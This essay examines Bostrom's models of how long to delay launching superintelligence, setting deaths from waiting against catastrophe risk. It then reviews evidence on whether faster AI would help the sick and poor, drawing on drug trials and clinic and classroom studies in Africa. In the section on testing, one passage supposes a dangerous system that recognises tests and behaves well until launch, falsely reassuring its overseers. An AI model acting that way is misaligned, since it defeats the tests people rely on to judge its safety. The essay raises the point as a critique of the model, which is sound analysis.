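Whether slowing AI would be cruel depends partly on how many deaths it would cause and how many it would prevent. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. For a simple comparison, suppose AI would prevent all of these deaths and a slowdown delays it by a year. The slowdown would then cause 62 million deaths. It would prevent as many, on average, if it lowered the catastrophe probability (the chance that launching advanced AI kills all or most people) by 0.76 percentage points, since a 0.76 per cent chance of losing 8.2 billion people also averages 62 million deaths.

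If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a year's delay would cause 6.2 million deaths, and lowering the risk by about 0.08 percentage points would offset them. The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay therefore depends heavily on the share of deaths AI could prevent.

If AI would prevent every death, each percentage point of catastrophe probability represents 82 million expected deaths, about as many as sixteen months of delay would cause. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent should then refuse any longer delay, even one that removed the danger completely. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent could accept a delay of 13 to 33 years on the same terms. Anthropic says it delayed its next model by six weeks. If that had delayed every cure in the world by six weeks, which it surely didn't, it would have caused about 7 million deaths. Reducing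 the probability of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points would have offset even that many.

This way of counting treats every death as an equal loss. Most people who die in a given year are old, and if AI cured their illnesses without stopping them from ageing, each might gain ten years. A catastrophe would take about forty years from the average person. If we count years of life instead of deaths, the break-even point for a year's delay falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.19. But if AI could stop ageing altogether, as Bostrom's models mostly assume, an eighty-year-old who died would lose as many future centuries as a child would, and counting every death equally would be about right.

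### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He estimates that the average person alive now has 40 more years to live, based on a median age of a little over 30 and a life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year. At that rate, a person could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

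Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general rule allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Call the yearly death rate m and the quality of a year of life q, with a 0 for life before the launch and a 1 for life after it. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect to live 1/m more years, so life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and life after a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better on average if

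x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Bostrom also tries a much smaller prize, in which people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. If life is no better than before, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. His results for both cases are:

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

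He has since said that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who claim that even a modest risk from AI would shorten our lives on average. That claim is wrong under the rule, because if superintelligence could make people live for centuries, the average life would be much longer even with a 10 per cent risk.

But very few people propose never building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually. Most of the argument is about how long to wait, and a rule that compares building it now with never building it doesn't help answer that question.

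### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets the launch date vary. During each year of waiting, people keep dying at the old rate, but safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two.

The best time to launch is when waiting any longer would do more harm than good. During any short wait, research lowers the risk of the launch, but some people die who would have survived the launch. While the risk is high, research lowers it a lot each year, and many of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. As the risk falls, waiting does less good and more harm, until the two are equal.

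In the notation of Bostrom's appendix, p₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom gets these results:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
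| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 11.9 months |

Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by 1 per cent a year, waiting adds so little safety that the deaths caused by delay outweigh it. If it cuts the risk by 99 per cent a year, one year removes nearly all of it, and there is no point in waiting longer. The longest waits come at rates in between, when research needs years to reduce the risk but makes enough progress to justify the delay.

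In the first row, researchers are making almost no progress and the launch has an even chance of killing everyone, yet the best option under the model is to launch today. This is because the alternative is that everyone now alive dies gradually, and the model gives no weight to the people who would come after them. Launching at once is still the best option with a starting risk of 95 per cent and no progress at all. Never launching becomes the best option only at 99 per cent.

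(One figure in the same set of results looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, while his formula gives about 31.)

### Impatience and fear of losing everything

So far the model has given a year of life in the year 3000 the same value as one next year. Many people value later years less, and Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 years to about 18. The limit on risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Whether people would live for a thousand years or a million also hardly matters, because the later centuries count for almost nothing.

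Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now, which makes waiting more costly. Finally he allows for aversion to risk. As he says, few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He represents this with a curve on which each extra year adds a little less value than the last. For risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, his tables give these waits:

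| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | none | 6.7 years |
| And aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future more heavily can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If a launch would only make life longer, an impatient person waits, because he cares less about the distant centuries and more about surviving the next few years. If it would also make life much better, he wants that improvement soon, which is a reason to launch earlier. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and life twice as good after launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

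In this model, unlike in the choice between now and never, a better life after the launch doesn't justify unlimited haste. Once that life is good enough, the decision depends on the chance of reaching it, and waiting can improve that chance. With 3 per cent discounting and risk that falls by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 34 per cent.

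However, Bostrom assumes a very mild aversion to risk, which he takes from health economics studies of how people value longer lives. Leaving discounting aside, at his medium setting a woman with 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between dying immediately and living 80 more years, but would accept if she could win about 102 years. At his highest setting, she would need 116. Many people would refuse even the 102-year and 116-year gambles, and modelling their preferences would give longer recommended waits than those in his tables.

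### A death rate three times too high

All these models share a simplification that favours haste. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that everyone, whatever their age, has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual figure of 62 million.

Both rates can be consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, because most people die late in life. A girl of ten has decades ahead of her and almost no chance of dying this year. A constant death rate instead gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so too many people die early and too few die late. About 8 per cent of the people now alive would still be living in a century. For a delay of several decades, these errors partly cancel out, but for a delay of a year or two the model greatly overstates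 the number of deaths.

Bostrom doesn't calculate how much this matters, but anyone can with the formula in his appendix. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, launching now gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years of life. If everyone waits a year at Bostrom's death rate, 97.5 per cent of them are still alive to benefit. For the later launch to do as well, the risk must fall to about 18.05 per cent, a cut of 1.95 points. At the actual death rate, 99.2 per cent are still alive, and a cut of 0.54 points is enough.

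(The ledger gave 0.76 points for the same year. The new figure is lower because a fifth of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway, and because everyone else gets to live through the extra year.)

On Bostrom's death rate, researchers would have to remove about a tenth of the risk in a year to justify waiting. On the actual rate, they would have to remove less than 3 per cent. If they removed a tenth every year, switching to the actual rate would raise the best wait from 8.1 months to about 11 years. That estimate is slightly too long because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait is still much nearer to ten years than to one.

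Even with the correction, launching at once is best if the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. But Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest depends more on this simplification than his many robustness checks suggest, because none of them changes it to match the real death rate. He does try a rate that drops to 1 in 1,400 or doubles to 1 in 20, but only once the technology is ready.

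### Waiting at the end

In the models so far, someone could launch superintelligence today. Since nobody can, Bostrom next divides the wait into the time before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence and a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that safety research moves fastest just after the system exists. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls at a steady 5 or 10 per cent a year until the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, by 25 per cent over the next year, more slowly for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that.

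Suppose the system is five years away and risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best pause is 3.6 months, and the risk is down to about 8 per cent by the end of the pause. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk ends at about 15 per cent.

Those two answers match dates that Bostrom built into the model. The burst of fast research lasts 3.6 months, and the next stage ends 1.3 years after the system arrives. Bostrom's results repeatedly fall on one of these two dates or on 6.3 years, when the third stage ends. In these results, the best time to end the pause is when research slows down, and Bostrom chose when that happens. Nobody knows whether researchers would have a few productive months or years with a real system. The results support pausing late, if one accepts that late research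 is more productive, but they are very weak evidence for pausing briefly.

Bostrom also asks what a planner would do if she could hurry the first stage. In the scenario with a five-year wait and a 20 per cent risk, she would build the system as soon as possible and launch it 1.3 years later, 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This part of his paper supports accelerationists most directly. It assumes that the only harm in hurrying is that it cuts short the slower research done before the system is built. If companies that race to build a system are worse at studying it, or if people need time to learn from weaker systems, some of the gain from hurrying disappears.

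The last model adds tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, so the planner begins by giving equal weight to seven possible risks between 1 and 99 per cent, which average 50. Developers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 per cent of the time. The planner updates her estimate after each result, following a rule for responding to the evidence instead of fixing a date in advance.

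In the scenario with five years to go and 10 per cent yearly progress, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to about 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, where the system already exists, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Tests can therefore justify going faster as well as slower, which techno-optimists and their critics should both welcome. However, in Bostrom's model, dangerous systems do not disguise their behaviour during tests. A system that recognised tests and behaved well until its launch would pass every one, and the planner would grow more confident that it was safe when it was not.

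Bostrom warns that none of this amounts to a policy, partly because real pauses can backfire in ways the models leave out.

### Killing ninety-seven to help three

Average life expectancy is the same whether everyone shares a risk of death or that share of people is certain to die. One reader of Bostrom's paper therefore raised the extreme case of a machine that would kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The rule that permits a shared 97 per cent risk would also permit this massacre, which almost everyone would think monstrous.

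The reader went further, arguing that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble worse than the massacre, and so should reject it too. The massacre would leave about 250 million people to have children and carry on what humanity had begun, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. By the same reasoning, accepting a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would be at least as bad as killing 1.6 billion people to benefit the rest.

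Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The massacre would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

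These are good replies to part of the objection. Much of the massacre's horror comes from some people deliberately sacrificing others, which doesn't happen in a gamble that everyone shares. So the gamble's results may be worse, but it doesn't follow that the gamble is at least as wrong. But Bostrom's answer also means that life expectancy can't settle the question. If it matters who kills whom and how fairly people share the losses, a launch can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong.

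### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's larger omission is everyone not yet born, which surprised Häggström because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people think about the far future. Häggström points out that even when Bostrom allows for people's concern for others, he means only others now alive. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deflect criticism, since Bostrom can answer anyone who calls his conclusions reckless by saying that they merely follow from one moral view.

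Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, but he thinks it may be part of the truth and worth working out separately. He planned a second analysis that would count future people, but set it aside and says he might never finish it. Häggström thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the sequel. That is a fair complaint about the paper's likely influence, but it doesn't show a mistake in the reasoning.

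Bostrom had already done a rough version of the missing analysis in 2003. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling it would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. Bostrom goes on to reject speed as the priority, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for it.

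But Bostrom also argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If only people alive today are counted, the same reduction is worth a delay of sixteen months.

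In 2003 he also considered how someone should reason if they count only people who exist or will exist anyway. He said such a person would have to balance the danger of catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrived, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 paper works out this second argument in detail, so it is less of a change of mind than it seems.

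One reply to the argument from future generations is that AI might populate the future instead of humans. Barnett, who doesn't particularly favour humans over AI in the distant future, could say that the future would still be valuable if a superintelligence wiped out humanity and then created trillions of happy artificial minds. The catastrophe would be terrible for the people it killed, but the count of deaths from going ahead without delay already includes them.

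This reply works only if AI successors would be worth almost exactly as much as the people they replaced. If their future were worth 90 per cent of a human one, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years. For the justified delay to fall to ten years, the values of the two futures would have to match to within one part in a million. Someone who is truly indifferent between them, or thinks the AI future is as likely to be better as worse, can claim that they match. But there is reason to expect the AI future to be worth less, because an AI that killed everyone would have shown little regard for other minds, and nobody knows whether its successors would feel anything.

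Critics of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. He replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both observations are true, and they suggest that most people take a middle position, caring about posterity somewhat but much less than the 2003 argument would require.

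Even modest concern for future generations lengthens the delay that Bostrom's basic model supports. Suppose the risk that AI wipes out humanity starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year. In the model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent, and the average person would live 774 more years. One reader tried adding the assumption that people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations. They could then wait about 22 years and launch at half the risk, 16 per cent.

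A view that counts only existing people also has an odd consequence, because the set of existing people keeps changing. A planner who fixes a launch date today ignores the children who will be born before it. When the date arrives, those children exist, and most have a whole life to lose. A new planner with the same principles would have to count them and might well decide to wait longer.

### Growth and extinction

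Economists have compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction in terms of income. Bostrom summarises a model from the economist Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of killing everyone in each year it runs. A planner decides how long to run it, aiming to maximise total wellbeing. Unlike the risk in Bostrom's model, which comes once, at launch, the risk in Jones's model accumulates for as long as people use AI.

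Jones found that how much extinction risk is worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that being alive at today's income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, being dead is worth none, and each doubling of income adds another 0.7 units, however rich people already are. Then making everyone a thousand times richer would bring the total to about 13 units, and would be worth an extinction risk of up to 54 per cent.

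Suppose instead that the first doubling adds half a unit, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. However rich people become, the total never exceeds 7, so no amount of wealth is worth a risk of more than about 14 per cent. Many people's attitudes to money are probably closer to this second case, since extra wealth does little for someone who is already very rich.

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. Doubling the length of everyone's life at today's income would double the 6 units to 12, so it would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent in either case. Jones likewise found that the planner would accept much more risk if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. The argument for taking large risks with AI therefore rests mainly on medicine. Andreessen's promise of abundance for fifty billion people adds much less to it than he seems to think, at least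 for people who are already comfortable.

The planner in Jones's model can't make AI safer by waiting, so the model is a poor guide to a temporary pause. Other economic models suggest that growth can make societies safer. Bostrom cites one from 2020 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies are most at risk when they are advanced enough to build weapons that could end the world but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would get them through that period sooner, and could improve their chances of survival in the long run even if it raised the danger for a while. This gives people who care about future generations a reason to favor speed, but only if societies do spend heavily on safety once they are rich.

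### The inputs that decide it

Even a person who counts the whole human future wouldn't wait 10 million years, because waiting has its own dangers, such as wars and pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed those dangers against the one-off risk of launching AI. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the odds of success by no more than that year's other dangers would lower them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also implies that selfish people should accept more risk, because they could die of any cause while waiting, and their death would end everything they care about.

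Binder's condition and Bostrom's formula have almost the same form, so they can be compared. The figures below, which neither author gives, are the highest risks at which it would be right to stop waiting and launch. The last column assumes, for illustration, that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Living people only, at Bostrom's death rate | Living people only, at the actual death rate | The whole human future |
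|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1% | 0.1% |

How cautious someone should be about AI depends heavily on whose lives they count, but at least as much on how fast they think safety research reduces the risk. Someone who counts only people alive today and thinks research removes half the risk each year should be much more cautious than someone who counts all future people too and thinks it removes 1 per cent a year.

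Nobody has measured this speed. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99 per cent a year, which is honest but lets readers choose the answer they want. The rate during a slowdown could also differ from the rate now. Research might speed up if companies moved their best engineers from building models to checking them, or slow down if a pause cut off funding or access to the newest models.

The starting risk matters most. A techno-optimist who puts it below 0.1 per cent would launch at once in every cell of the table, and someone who puts it at 50 per cent would wait in all but one. They can reach these different answers while caring about the same people, and without either being callous. Bostrom and Häggström differ over whom to count, but Andreessen thinks the machine will obey us and Yudkowsky thinks it will kill us, so they would disagree about delay even if both counted only people now alive.

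## Whether faster AI would reach the sick and the poor

A more capable AI model would help a woman with tuberculosis in rural Malawi only after somebody had turned it into a medicine or a service, tested it, paid for it and brought it to her clinic. Andreessen assumes in his accusation that if AI comes later, relief comes later too, but how much a slowdown would hurt her depends on which of these steps it delays.

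### What each proposal would stop

A slowdown could restrict the training of new frontier models, the use of models already released, or specialised tools such as programs that predict protein shapes or read X-rays. Andreessen's "any deceleration" seems to cover all three, but most proposals to slow AI concern only new frontier models.

| Proposal | New frontier models | Models already in use | Specialised tools |
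|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | No training beyond the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | No effect | No effect |
| Amodei's pacing | Slower progress, with outside checks | No effect | Little effect |
| Public statement of October 2025 against superintelligence | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | No effect | No effect |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | A ban | Unclear | Slower progress |

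Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further, with a treaty that, in Bostrom's summary, would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Laboratories that design medicines also need computers and algorithms, so the treaty would probably hinder their work.

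Even a rule aimed only at frontier models would have some effect on medicine. A drug company may use a general model to read papers, write code and plan experiments. Companies also make small, cheap models by training them on the output of large ones. Slower progress at the frontier would therefore eventually slow improvement in the models that poor clinics can afford, though the clinics would keep everything they have now.

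### Drugs designed with AI

IntuitionLabs (2026), a firm that sells AI services to drug companies, reports that by October 2026 the FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The FDA doesn't record whether a drug's makers used AI, so different sources may count differently. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count, presented at a cancer conference, of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. Sixty of them had completed Phase 1, which tests a drug's safety in a small group of people.

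Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is probably the candidate closest to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for a rival pill. Takeda, which owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000 patients and expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The drug's designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people will argue over whether it counts as an AI drug. Psoriasis can make life miserable but seldom kills, so approval would save few of the lives that Andreessen counts.

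IntuitionLabs considers rentosertib the most advanced case. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose which protein to attack and to design the molecule. According to AI Plus Info's *AI Health Care*, eight healthy volunteers in Australia took the first doses in November 2021. The first patient in Phase 3, the large trial that comes before approval, took the drug in September 2026. After AI helped design the drug, its developers spent nearly five years testing it, and they still have to finish the largest trial. The first human doses came a year before ChatGPT's release, so a limit on frontier models would not have delayed the drug's discovery.

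ProMarket describes an analysis by the Boston Consulting Group of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in the past. In Phase 2, where researchers first test whether a drug helps patients, the success rate was about 40 per cent, which is normal for the industry. Too few had reached Phase 3 to calculate a meaningful success rate.

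Suppose 60 per cent of drugs that reach Phase 3 succeed. At the older rates, 12 of every 100 drugs entering human trials would get through all three phases. If 85 per cent passed Phase 1 and nothing else changed, about 20 would get through. That would be a valuable improvement, though the consultants call the net effect modest, and the numbers behind it are small.

Phase 2 is hard because a molecule can do what its designers intended and still not help patients if the designers were wrong about what causes the disease. AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at working out which molecules patients need. A techno-optimist can reply that a much more capable AI would understand disease better, which is why advancing the frontier matters. That may be right, but the record of today's tools isn't evidence for or against it.

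### The late train

AI has shortened the work that comes before human trials. Shroff (2026), in *Artificial intelligence designed drugs Hit 90% Phase I success rate in trials*, reports that some drug candidates now reach human trials in under 18 months, which used to take several years. The trials themselves usually take another eight to ten years. AI may help researchers find suitable patients and write up results, but they still have to wait for a lung disease to progress before they can see whether a drug is protecting a patient's lungs.

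Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure ageing, but he thinks the systems that come just before it are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach enough people to make a difference worldwide.

The two men could both be right, since a cure can exist for years before many people get it. But a drug discovered in 2031 that needed eight years of trials would reach patients in 2039, after Amodei's ten years had run out. His forecast therefore holds only if most of the discoveries come very soon or trials become much shorter. He argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any benefit. Some examples support him. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that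 worked extremely well, went from its first human trial to American approval in under three years, and the first Covid vaccines took less than one. Trials of drugs to prevent dementia would be harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait to see who develops it.

Even a short slowdown could harm patients, despite the years that trials take, because a delay in discovering a drug usually delays its arrival by the same amount. If researchers discover a drug a year later and then test it for eight years, patients get it a year later.

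If there are already too few doctors, patients and funds to test every promising drug, a drug discovered later may still start its trial on the same day. AI could lengthen the queue by producing candidates faster than anyone can test them. Part of a delay in frontier AI would therefore never reach patients, but nobody has measured how much.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

A poor patient might benefit sooner from better advice than from a new drug. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich OECD countries. In low- and middle-income countries, about 60 per cent of the people whose deaths health care could have prevented had already reached a clinic or hospital. An AI system that caught mistakes there could save many lives with existing drugs.

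AI models do well on written medical cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki et al., 2025) compares models with clinicians in Kenya and cites a similar comparison in Rwanda, where experts scored the models 0.7 to 0.9 points above local clinicians on a five-point scale. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the local language, but still beat the clinicians.

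Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried such a model on real patients. Most of them see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma rather than a doctor. A program called AI Consult reads what the officer types into the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied it for Penda and OpenAI in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Devex, a news service on international development, reports that they looked at nearly 40,000 visits and found 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment.

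*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested in a randomised trial whether patients did better. The researchers gave the tool to 52 clinical officers chosen at random, while 51 others worked without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the results were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more.

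Officers with the tool did write better notes and choose more appropriate diagnoses and treatments. The AI cost about four cents a patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The trial may understate the tool's benefit elsewhere, because Penda already audits its clinicians closely and a worse clinic would have more mistakes to correct. Only six patients died during the trial, and researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays.

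Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious warning. The experts considered about 92 per cent of its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in fewer than 20 per cent of the cases and ignored it in 23 per cent, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released a year earlier. In these cases the AI had usually given good advice already and the difficulty was getting people to act on it, though a cleverer model might earn more trust.

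*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of two clinics in Nigeria, also found that AI advice made treatment plans look better in the notes without clearly improving care. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of their patients after reading the advice. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes, without knowing which came from AI-assisted visits, preferred the AI-assisted plans. But doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

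### Classrooms in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The results in schools are more encouraging. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the World Bank in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery gave 657 pupils, mostly about 15 years old, the chance to attend twelve after-school English sessions over six weeks, while 671 others carried on as usual. Pupils shared computers in pairs and talked to Microsoft's Copilot while a teacher kept them on task. Those offered the sessions scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

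De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The figure is that large partly because pupils in such schools learn little in an ordinary year. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from up to 18 additional hours of supervised English rather than the AI. Only 64 per cent of the pupils who won the lottery and 50 per cent of those who lost it sat the final test, though the researchers still found a benefit after adjusting for this in two ways.

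A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a study of 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers in half the classes used Google's AI in about half their normal lessons for eight weeks, and the other classes had the same number of lessons without it. The pupils who used AI gained 0.258 standard deviations more, though the plausible range is from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to write and score the tests.

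Stronger pupils gained more in both countries, and in Nigeria pupils from better-off homes did too. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started equally far below it only about 0.06. Google's researchers admit that more capable AI won't fix this by itself, and suspect that motivation and weak reading hold the others back. Slower progress in frontier AI would therefore probably do very little harm to the pupils furthest behind, since they first need help to use the AI that already exists.

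### Who can get it, and when

AI can reach a poor country almost at once if people there have internet access. Google updated Gemini in November 2025, and the pupils in Sierra Leone used the new model for the last three weeks of the trial.

But they had tablets or computers and a working connection, which most people in the poorest countries lack. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23 per cent in low-income ones. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with about 14 per cent in the South. A better chatbot doesn't directly help someone without electricity, though it might help her clinic.

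Medicines have often reached the poor much more slowly. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, and American deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half within a year. But at the end of 2003, according to the World Health Organization, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, roughly 2 per cent of those who needed them. The drugs had cost over $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered to supply them for $350, but poor countries still needed money to buy them and clinics to hand them out. For most of those years the obstacles were patents, prices and politics, which greater intelligence in the laboratory would not have removed.

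If scientists had developed the combination drugs for HIV a year later, Americans with HIV would have waited a year longer for them, and many would have died. Africans with HIV might have waited hardly any longer, because their wait ended when donors agreed to pay. Or they might have lost the full year as well, since nobody could have campaigned for cheap versions of drugs that didn't exist.

The wait can be shorter. American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months, in June 2025, and the first doses arrived in Eswatini and Zambia that November. Donors and the manufacturer had planned for this. People who want AI to help the poor quickly could plan ahead in the same way for whatever it discovers.

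### Hope in poorer countries

Surveys often find that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones. A 47-country survey published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025 found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. The figure in Stanford's AI index is likewise much higher for Indonesia than for the United States. However, that figure comes from Ipsos, a polling company that recruits people online and warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia are more urban, educated and well-off than the population. The Indonesian sample therefore over-represents the people most likely to benefit from AI.

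A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that concern about AI did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, much like Americans, but only 16 per cent of people in rich South Korea were. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans and 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans, Germans and Japanese.

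People who have seen mobile phones bring banking to villages without a bank have good reason to hope that AI will bring similar benefits. But that hope is not evidence that the benefits will arrive, and many of the poorest people have heard too little about AI to have a settled opinion about it.

### Remedies that already exist

Malaria killed about 600,000 people in 2024, and tuberculosis about 1.2 million. Doctors can cure nearly all malaria and most tuberculosis with existing drugs. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. Critics can fairly ask why people who say they are desperate to save the poor talk so much more about AI than about mosquito nets.

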